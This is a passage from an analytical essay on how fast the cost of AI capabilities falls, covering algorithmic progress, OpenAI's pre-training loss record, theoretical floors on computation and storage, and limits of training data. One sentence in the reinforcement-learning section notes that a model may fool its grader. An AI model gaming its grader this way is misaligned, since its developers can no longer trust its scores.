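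Much of the uncertainty comes from the rate of algorithmic progress, for which Tadepalli pools four estimates. Taken alone, the prices of open-weight models imply returns of about 1.36, the pre-training study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues 1.15, and a study of image classifiers 1.07. The part of progress that does not depend on scale implies only 0.10. Whether research by AI systems on a fixed stock of chips would accelerate therefore depends heavily on how much of past progress required bigger training runs. Published estimates of the returns from other fields and methods range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

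His model requires both fast efficiency gains and AI systems that quickly take over the remaining human research tasks. He estimates those returns at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, but he says this is not the probability of an explosion in AI progress.

The largest omission is the computation that researchers need to test their ideas. If experiments are the bottleneck, millions of AI researchers could be waiting for the same chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, discusses recent evidence from Anthropic, where extra research labour from AI seems to have roughly doubled the pace of progress without hitting this bottleneck. He thinks this is enough to reject the most pessimistic views, but still thinks a shortage of computation could slow research later.

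The equation also cannot show where progress would end. With returns above one, it predicts infinite efficiency after a finite time, which is impossible if a capability needs even a few operations. It can therefore describe progress only while efficiency is far from its limit.

### OpenAI's loss record

Most of the data behind these estimates end in 2025 or earlier. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published newer evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. This loss is the log-perplexity, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

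The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. Across these three models, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 of the models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues, steady growth in effective compute would instead have flattened the curve gradually as the loss approached its irreducible term.

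A lower loss means higher effective compute, which can come from better algorithms or more chips. If the scaling law's exponents are 0.3, as in the earlier illustration, and the irreducible term is 0.5, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes roughly 20 times as much effective compute. It takes about seven times as much if the term is 0.3 and 80 times as much if it is 0.6, and the true value for OpenAI's test data is unknown. A 20-fold increase could come from a run 20 times as large with the old methods, or one four times as large with methods five times as efficient. Only the more efficient methods would lower other developers' costs, cutting the cost of catching up fivefold once they spread.

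Raschka wishes for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would separate the two. Without it, the best evidence is the circumstances of the jump. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that publicly known facts explain most of it. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for about two years. Around March 2026, it produced a model, code-named Spud, that its president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then use the improvements and chips it had accumulated in the meantime.

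This explanation fits the record. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then dropped sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. If OpenAI put two years of research into use within a few months, the average over the whole period measures its pace better than the slope since February does. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by about 0.06 a year over roughly four years, which is nearly three times METR's slope for the early period and well under half its slope for 2026.

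There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI used a small sample of code from its own codebase. It also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. Newer models may also have trained on a larger share of code, which would improve their loss on code more than their general ability. But in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov's results barely changed when he measured loss on web pages or mixed text instead of code, which makes this last problem look less serious.

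### Progress that the loss leaves out

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), also falls over time. He notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which now contributes much of what models can do. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

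Ivanov estimated how much recent progress is not reflected in the loss. He used the loss and release date of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models, which rose by 13.3 points a year. A group whose budget only let it reach a given loss would therefore still have obtained a better model each year. Some of that gain may have come from distilling stronger models, so it might not be available to a developer working alone.

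OpenAI's loss fell abruptly in 2026, but two general indexes of capability show no matching break in their trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A sevenfold faster fall in loss therefore does not mean that useful capability improved, or its cost fell, seven times as fast.

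### Is a slowdown visible?

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that frontier progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability when reasoning models arrived. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, continued to improve at its old pace. Heavier spending on reinforcement learning and inference contributed to the acceleration, so the acceleration does not show that the cost of a given capability fell faster.

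The increases may also have been one-time jumps. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, with a roughly steady pace before and after each change. Both companies may have got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. If so, the higher pace might last only while that method has room to grow.

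The gains from new ideas have not obviously shrunk. According to the forum reply on open data, Muon, a recent rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, needs about half as much computation as its predecessor, which had itself saved about as much over the rule before it. In the small-model contest, an original idea for the network's attention mechanism appeared as late as the 58th record. But both examples come from lists of successes, and nobody counts the failed attempts. They also do not show how much more effort each success took, and the number of researchers has more than doubled each year.

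Progress has slowed most clearly on old capabilities. For the weakest models in the price data, all factors other than cheaper hardware together lowered prices only about 1.2-fold a year. One possible reason is that scale-dependent methods help small models least. That would not imply that progress on newer capabilities is about to slow. The training cost of those capabilities could be falling anywhere from threefold to 60-fold a year, and OpenAI's loss record does not narrow the range.

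## Is there a least amount of computation that a capability requires?

Every capability a machine can have requires some minimum amount of computation. Each method that passes a given test uses a whole number of operations, and any collection of whole numbers has a smallest member. But finding the method that uses the fewest operations by trying them all is hopeless, because there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of just 1,000 bits and only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

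The minimum also depends on what the builder already has. A minimum for training applies only to a builder who has no copy of the finished model, and it is lower for a builder who can use other people's methods and datasets.

### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain shows that some finite amount of computation is enough to learn what a human expert knows. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that a person learns for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. A lifetime's learning then takes

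10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a hundredth of the computation in the reference run, and it would cost about $2 million at late-2026 rental prices. If developers learned to train as efficiently as the brain does, thousands of organisations could therefore afford to train a human-level model.

The figure of 10¹⁵ is very uncertain, because brains don't do floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, multiplied the number of signals that cross synapses each second by the 1 to 100 FLOP that a computer might need to imitate each one. The result was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Over 30 years, that gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost $20,000 to $200 million. At the top of the range, the brain uses as much computation as the reference run, so it isn't evidence that a system could learn the same things with less computation.

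A newborn's brain also starts with a structure and a way of learning that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Cotra (2020), in a draft report on AI timelines, estimated that all the nervous systems over that time performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ times the computation of one lifetime's learning.

Whether to count evolution's work depends on which cost is being estimated. It is relevant to the cost of reaching a capability first, because the first developer has to find a good learning method, though researchers can search less blindly than evolution did. It is much less relevant to catch-up cost. Forethought notes that the human genome holds at most about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, so everything evolution discovered about learning fits in a small file. If researchers found an equally good design and published it, later developers could use it without repeating the search.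 People also learn from languages and books that earlier generations produced, and the 10²⁴ FLOP figure excludes that work too.

### Room below the brain

In its earlier research note, Forethought estimated that better software could improve effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. The note assumed that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6, which did not exist yet, as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Training GPT-6 would then take 10²⁹ FLOP, five orders of magnitude more than a human brain uses in a lifetime. The note also assumed that each of the model's operations would be as useful as one of the brain's. It added 4 to 10 orders of magnitude to those five for learning more efficiently than people do, which gives a range of 9 to 15 with a midpoint of 12.

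The first five orders of magnitude depend on assuming a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP. At late-2026 rental prices, that run would cost $200 billion, about 20 times Anthropic's entire spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Forethought's longer paper instead assumes 10²⁸ FLOP for the first AI system that can fully automate AI research. This puts developers one order of magnitude closer to the limit, which in both cases is 10¹⁴ to 10²⁰ FLOP, or 4 to 10 orders of magnitude below the brain's 10²⁴.

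The 4 to 10 orders of magnitude come from a list of guesses:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000-fold |
| Spending all the time on relevant material | 3 to 10-fold |
| Better-quality material | 3 to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100-fold |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10-fold |
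| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30-fold |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3 to 10-fold |

Multiplying the low figures gives a factor of about 7,000, or 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought reduced the upper figure to 10 orders of magnitude because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the items may overlap.

The first item has the widest range and rests on the weakest analogy. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a language model makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation when it trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but receives only about 10⁹ data points in about 30 years, at one per second. If the same law applied to brains, a much smaller network with more experience could learn as much with about 30,000 times less computation.

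Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. The best split of the reduced budget would then be about 500 million parameters and 10 billion tokens. A honeybee's brain has roughly a billion synapses, so the extrapolation implies that a network with half as many connections could match a person after the equivalent of 300 years of experience, at one token per second. That could be true, but a law measured on text is poor evidence for it, especially since a second of human experience contains far more than one token. Without this item, the product of the guesses runs from about 3 to 9 orders of magnitude.

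A more serious problem with using the estimate to find a cost floor is that it measures how much better models could become with the same training computation. Forethought says the room to reach the same capability with less computation "could be much smaller". It gives the example that nobody could train a human-level system with the computation GPT-4 uses for one pass through its network. Some methods also save less in smaller training runs, which is another reason to expect less room for such reductions.

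Little of the range is believable when applied downwards. At 10²⁰ FLOP, training a human-level system would cost $200. At 10¹⁴ FLOP, it would take a quarter of a second on one H100 and cost a fiftieth of a cent. That much computation could train a network of 500 million parameters on about 33,000 tokens, less than the length of a short novel. No known method comes close to producing an expert from so little training.

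Other researchers expect much less progress. Erdil and Barnett (2025), as Forethought reports, doubt that AI systems improving their own software could sustain explosive progress for more than one order of magnitude. A gain of that size would lower the cost of the reference run to $20 million. Their doubt is about how far such research would get rather than the least computation any method could use, so both estimates can be right. One order of magnitude seems too low for the total possible improvement, since the gains between 2012 and 2023 were already much larger, although most of them depended on scale. But twelve orders of magnitude would far exceed anything researchers have achieved. The largest gain Forethought cites for language models is 100-fold in three years, for performance at the level of GPT-2.

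### Proving a minimum

The computation the brain uses gives only an upper limit on the minimum. A lower limit requires a proof that covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Mathematicians now have such a proof for matrix multiplication, which dominates the computation in AI, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*.

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The schoolbook way to multiply two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns takes *n*³ multiplications, because each of the *n*² entries in the answer is a sum of *n* products. In 1969 Volker Strassen divided each matrix into four blocks and found a way to combine them that takes seven block multiplications instead of eight. Repeating this inside each block reduces the number of operations to about *n*^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of *n* that any method can approach as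 *n* grows.

Decades of work brought the best known exponent for matrix multiplication down to about 2.371. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that methods exist with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 (2.25). Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) simplified the proof in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* and extended it from the complex numbers to every field (a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). OpenAI's proof did not produce an actual algorithm, but Pass (2026) constructed one in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*.

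The basic step in Pass's construction uses *c* multiplications of polynomials to obtain *c* + 2 results. It arranges the calculation so that most intermediate terms cancel, which leaves a gap of zeros in the output, and then fits an additional result into the gap. Repeating the step gives any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/*c*)

With *c* = 10 this is 2.367, already slightly better than the record before OpenAI's work. As *c* grows, it approaches 9/4.

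In November OpenAI announced a proof that no method of matrix multiplication can have an exponent below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that, if the proof is correct, multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes at least *n*^(9/4) ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. Dividing the schoolbook count by this minimum gives the largest possible saving for each matrix size.

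| Matrix size (*n*) | Schoolbook multiplications | Proved minimum | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁶ | 16,000 | 63-fold |
| 1,000 | 10⁹ | 2.8 million | 360-fold |
| 10,000 | 10¹² | 500 million | 2,000-fold |

Large language models multiply matrices with thousands of rows and columns. For *n* = 10,000, the exponents alone would allow a 1,000-fold saving, and the factor of one half doubles it to 2,000-fold. If the reference run consisted entirely of such multiplications, the best conceivable method would cut its cost from $200 million to $100,000. Nobody knows how to get near that saving. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constants are so large that it would save nothing on matrices of any practical size.

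The bound applies to multiplying two given matrices, but a developer seeking a capability can choose a network that uses different ones. Suppose a layer multiplies by a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix of parameters. Replacing it with ten separate 1,000 × 1,000 blocks cuts the number of multiplications to a tenth, even with the schoolbook method. The new layer computes a different function, but if the model still learns the task, the developer has saved computation without contradicting the bound. The bound also assumes exact answers, whereas neural networks tolerate rounding errors, and it does not imply that learning requires matrix multiplication.

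Before 2026, proofs of this kind were extremely rare. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he never expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are far harder to solve than their solutions are to check. On the same day, OpenAI also determined almost exactly how many linear operations the Fourier transform needs to split a signal into its frequencies. A signal of *N* values takes about *N* × √(log *N*) operations.

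The matrix proof works by contradiction. If a faster algorithm existed, it could be used to repeatedly compress networks that check whether a list contains duplicates, until they used less computation than a separately proved minimum. That minimum is also new. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that it grows as *n* times a power of log *n* for a list of *n* items, and that all earlier bounds for problems of this kind grew only in proportion to *n*. So until November 2026, nobody could prove that even a task as simple as finding duplicates takes much more work than reading the list.

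AI may soon prove many more such minimums, and Aaronson now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. It would still be difficult to prove minimums for dangerous capabilities, because a proof needs an exact definition of the task, and "find exploitable flaws in software" has none. Even with a definition, these theorems usually concern the hardest cases, while an attacker only needs a program that finds some of the flaws in real software.

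### How much a parameter can hold

Storage sets a firmer limit. A model with *N* parameters of *b* bits each has 2^(*bN*) possible settings, so it cannot hold more than *bN* bits of information. A billion 16-bit parameters can hold at most 16 billion bits, or two gigabytes, whatever the training method.

In practice, models hold less than this. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on invented biographies so that they knew exactly how much information the text contained. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the parameters to eight bits made no difference, but rounding them to four reduced the capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings, which a model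 can only memorise, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. The two figures are fairly close given how different the material was.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. A good laptop can run a model of that size, so the storage limit does little to stop individuals from running models with broad factual knowledge.

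A specialised model could be much smaller. Suppose a field's essential knowledge fills 100 books of a million characters each, and each character carries about one bit of information, a common estimate for English. Those 100 million bits would fit in 50 million parameters at the higher capacity of two bits per parameter. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist after whom the Landauer limit is named) estimated that an adult remembers about a billion bits in total, which would fit in 500 million parameters. Neither figure includes the skill of using the knowledge.

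These capacities also give a rough cost for training facts into a model. Suppose the text carries one bit of knowledge per token and the model is trained on each fact 100 times, so it stores one bit per parameter. To learn *K* bits, it then needs *K* parameters and 100*K* tokens. At six operations per parameter and token, training takes 600*K*² FLOP. For the 100 million bits of the specialised field, that is 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which costs about $12. For 14 billion bits, it is 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP and about $240,000. These figures are not minimums, because a better method might need fewer repetitions. They suggest that most of the $200 million spent on the reference run goes to something other than storing facts.

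The storage limit does show that one popular trend has to end. Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

where the effective parameters are the number that a reference model would need to score as well. If a model with 3 billion parameters matches a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 2. Among open-weight models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, or roughly 12-fold a year.

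At that rate, a score that takes 100 billion parameters today would take about 50 million in three years and 340,000 in five. Those 340,000 parameters would hold 84 kilobytes at 2 bits each, or about 150 kilobytes at 3.6 bits, which is about as much as a short book in plain text. Such a model could not pass a closed-book exam covering dozens of academic subjects, so the trend must slow down within about five years for tests that depend on broad factual knowledge. The argument is weaker for tests of reasoning, because nobody has measured how many bits a reasoning skill takes up.

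Rising density also does not mean that training gets cheaper at the same rate, because developers often improve a small model by training it for longer. Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter, when about 20 per parameter would have made the best use of the training budget. The extra training saves money for a company with many users because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The densing law is therefore better evidence about how much memory a finished model needs than about how much it costs to train.

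A model can get around the storage limit by looking facts up in a database. The facts then take up disk space instead of parameters, and the model doesn't have to learn them in training. It still needs enough knowledge to search for the right facts and interpret the results, but that may be much less than the database contains.

Longer reasoning can also replace stored knowledge. There are about 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and memorising their products as separate facts, at up to 27 bits each, would fill about a billion parameters. A model that has learned long multiplication needs only the procedure and can work out each product. It uses more computation on every answer, so some of the computation moves from training to inference. This works only for facts that follow from something the model knows. A model cannot deduce the unpublished result of a laboratory experiment, so keeping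 such results secret can make a capability harder to obtain even when computation is cheap.

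## Does a limited supply of data keep costs up?

The cost estimates so far mostly assume that a developer can get as much training text as it wants. A developer that runs short has to compensate with a larger network, which makes training more expensive. Past a certain point, no amount of computation makes up for the missing text.

### Replacing text with computation

In the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, a network with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens has a loss of *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β. They estimated that *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the reference run of 10²⁶ FLOP would train a network of 0.9 trillion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. Its loss would be

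*L* = 1.69 + 0.035 + 0.079 = 1.804

Suppose the developer has only 9 trillion tokens. The data term rises from 0.079 to 0.097, so the parameter term has to fall from 0.035 to 0.018 to reach the same loss. That takes a network seven times as large, which needs seven times as much computation per token. With half as many tokens, the run needs 3.6 times as many operations in total.

| Training tokens | Parameters needed | Cost of the same loss |
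|---|---|---|
| 18 trillion | 0.9 trillion | $200 million |
| 9 trillion | 6.6 trillion | $720 million |
| 6 trillion | 144 trillion | $10.5 billion |
| Under 5 trillion | No number is enough | Unreachable |

With fewer than 5 trillion tokens, the data term alone exceeds 0.114, the sum of both terms in the original run. These figures are extrapolated far beyond the networks Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and they assume the model reads each token only once.

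### How much text exists

The best-known estimate of the supply comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024). They multiplied the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the average amount of text on a page. Their central estimate for the indexed web is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. They think developers can use only 10 to 40% of web text without making their models worse, but can train on that portion several times. With both adjustments, they estimate the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens.

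The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. The 2024 forecast was that developers would be using the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. If they trained smaller models for longer to save on inference, they would reach that point about a year earlier. A run that used all the text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 500 times the reference run. That would cost $100 billion at late-2026 rental prices, so developers might run short of money first.

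The forecast still looks reasonable in late 2026, although leading developers keep the size of their training sets secret. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. If training sets grew 2.4-fold a year from that size, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2027.

Earlier warnings that data would run out came too soon. According to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), the 2022 version of the estimate was that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* recounts similar claims by Elon Musk, who said AI had exhausted all human data, and by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who spoke of "peak data". Yet Cotra and Denain found that the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster since February 2026 than before. If gw is right that OpenAI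 was catching up on delayed training runs, it must have had enough data for those runs. The loss record does not show how much of that data was public text.

Some kinds of text are much scarcer than text as a whole. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code, mathematics, medical data and languages other than English as scarce. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, puts Chinese at 1.3% of web content. If the same share applies to tokens, the indexed web has under 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering, too few for the reference run. China's government plans to build national datasets by 2028, and Chinese developers can also train on English.

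Private text would help less than its volume suggests. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but that training on this text would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. Using people's messages would also violate their privacy, and no single company holds them all.

Paying people to write general training text would cost far more than the computing. A person typing for eight hours a day would produce 7 million words a year, so writing the 18 trillion tokens for the reference run would take about two million people a year. At $20,000 each, their wages would total $40 billion, 200 times the computing bill. Training is affordable only because people have already written the text for other reasons and copying it costs very little.

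### Reading the same text again

An epoch is one pass through the training data. To measure how much additional epochs help, Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. They trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters for four epochs on 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion unique tokens.

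They summarised the results in a formula for effective data, the amount of new text that would have been as useful:

*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R** × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R**))

*U* is the number of different tokens, *R* is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and *R** is a constant estimated at about 15. Four epochs mean three repetitions, so *D*′ is 3.7 times *U*, which is almost as good as having four times as much different text. Sixteen epochs raise *D*′ to about 10.5 times *U*. *D*′ never exceeds 16 times *U*, however many times the text is repeated.

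A developer with 4.9 trillion tokens could not match the reference run in a single pass at any price, but four passes would be worth 18 trillion new tokens. The formula also discounts parameters when a network is large for its data. With both discounts, the run would need roughly 20 to 40% more computation, raising its cost from $200 million to between $240 million and $280 million.

More recent experiments suggest that heavy repetition is worse than the formula implies. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared training on repeated text with measured runs on new text. A second epoch was worth 87 to 102% as much as new text. At about 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after roughly five epochs. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text, which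 is impossible under the older formula. Their fitted model predicts that, with a fixed amount of text, extra computation eventually makes the result worse.

That happens because the network starts to memorise its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found ways to delay this. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and asked how good a model could become if computation were free. With standard settings, a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. They then strengthened weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small and discourages memorising, and performance kept improving as networks grew. The best setting for their largest networks was about 30 times the usual one.

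Combining several networks helped even more. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks, each with 1.4 billion parameters, worked as well as giving the standard method 3.75 times as much text. Kim and colleagues estimate that infinitely many, infinitely large networks would raise this to 5.17 times. In a test on mathematical text, eight networks trained on 4 billion tokens outscored one trained on 73 billion with default settings, though some of that gain came from better settings rather than averaging.

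This method saves text but takes far more computation. By a rough calculation, training the five networks took about 10,000 times as much computation as one pass over the same text with a network of the usual size. At the same multiple, the reference run would cost $2 trillion. The finished model need not be so expensive to use, though. Kim and colleagues trained a single network of 300 million parameters on text generated by eight such networks, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

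### Text written by models

That last result is surprising because training on text from other models can also do harm. In model collapse, each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output, and the rare parts of human writing gradually disappear. Suppose a model uses a word once in every 1,000 words and the next model trains on a sample of 1,000 words. The probability that the sample doesn't contain the word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If the second model never uses the word, no later generation can learn it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines total collapse, the extreme case, as a model eventually producing only one token.

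Developers can keep the human text they already have, though the spread of AI-written text may make the danger seem to be growing. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that more than a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI authorship.

When models are trained on the output of earlier models, errors build up much less if the earlier data is kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) tests this with language models and with a simple statistical model whose error can be calculated exactly. In the simple model, if each generation's output replaces the earlier data, the error after ten generations is ten times as large as after the first. If the output is added to the earlier data, the error never exceeds about 1.6 times its first value. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which adding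 new human data in every generation also prevented collapse.

A model can avoid collapse and still be worse than one trained on human text alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes how this can happen when developers keep adding new data without discarding any, because the share of synthetic text can grow too large. Developers therefore need a way to pick out the good output. In mathematics, programming and games, a computer can do this by checking the answer.

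### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning uses such checks directly. According to Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers, the developer gives the model a task, such as repairing a program, and an environment to work in, such as a copy of the program's files. The developer also needs a reliable grader to score the model's attempts, but doesn't need an example of a good solution.

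DeepSeek built R1-Zero, released in 2025, by taking a model that had only been pre-trained and rewarding it for correct final answers and for following a set format. Its score on a US mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71% without any human-written solutions to imitate. The model had already been trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so this method added to human data rather than replacing it.

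Reinforcement learning also uses computation in place of data. A grade of pass or fail gives at most one bit of information, even if the attempt was thousands of tokens long. If the model passes only 2% of the time, the grade gives about 0.14 bits on average. Further gains also take more training. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning of its model MAI-Thinking-1 for "log-linear" improvement over thousands of steps, which means that each equal gain requires multiplying the total number of steps by the same factor. If going from 100 to 1,000 steps added ten points to a score, the next ten points would take another 9,000 steps.

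Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3% at the start, and one said that developers might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Frontier developers therefore keep needing harder tasks. The model may also find a way to fool the grader, and suppliers can prevent this only by revising each task many times.

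The method works best where a computer can quickly check the result, for example by verifying a proof or testing whether an attack on a piece of software succeeds. Checking a new idea in biology may take weeks in a laboratory, so computation alone cannot produce much training data there.

### Who pays for data

Public web text is almost free to download, but the tasks and expert answers used in later training are not. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed said a task costs roughly $200 to $2,000, though an especially complex programming task can occasionally cost $20,000. A copy of a simple website for a model to practise on costs about $20,000, and a good replica of a complex product such as the office messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000.

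Total spending on training data has grown quickly. In 2025 Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments within a year. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce and grade training material, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that develop foundation models. Mercor raised another $750 million in November, according to Foody (2026) in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

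Developers also sometimes pay for existing writing (Fortune, 2024). Legal claims can make it much more expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a case over pirated copies. That sum was compensation for past copying, not a market price for a licence.

These sums are small next to the cost of computation. Barber and Denain compare Anthropic's possible $1 billion with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computation for R&D in 2026. But data costs do not fall when chips get cheaper. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, whose wages depend on what they could earn elsewhere. As models improve, writing tasks that challenge them may also require rarer skills.

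Suppose a developer needs 10,000 training tasks and pays experts $1,000 for each one. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, of about $2,400 in computation per task. The tasks would then cost $10 million and the computation $24 million, for a total of $34 million. If computation became ten times cheaper, the total would fall to $12.4 million. If it became 1,000 times cheaper, the total would still be slightly over $10 million. Expert labour would therefore set a minimum cost for a developer that had to commission all its own tasks.

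The minimum cost of data would fall if AI systems could write the tasks themselves. Barber and Denain's interviews suggest that this was not yet easy, since one researcher worried about contractors secretly using language models and several called quality control the main difficulty. Models have improved since then, and in fields with reliable automatic checks, each task could require much less labour.

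### Data for the leader and for the follower

Even when a task remains expensive to write, developers can share the cost, because a task is a file and doesn't wear out with use. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive use of a task costs four to five times as much as shared use. Contrary Research reports that Surge, one of Mercor's competitors, sells ready-made datasets of expert reasoning. SemiAnalysis describes the website copies as one-time purchases. If 20 developers equally shared the $10 million cost of the tasks in the example, each would pay $500,000. Once somebody published the tasks, later developers would pay nothing.

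Old tasks are also especially useful to developers who are behind. When a leading model passes a task 70% of the time, its developer has little further use for that task, but a weaker model might pass it only 5% of the time and could still learn a lot from it. The leading developer therefore has to pay for new tasks at each stage that those behind can avoid buying by using its old ones.

Scarce text could also slow progress at the frontier without raising the cost of catching up. A shortage in 2028 would affect developers trying to train on hundreds of trillions of tokens, but the reference run needs only 18 trillion, or about 5 trillion if each is used four times. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, holds about 130 trillion tokens. If a developer can use 10 to 40% of them, that leaves 13 to 52 trillion, which is more than the 5 trillion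 needed with repetition.

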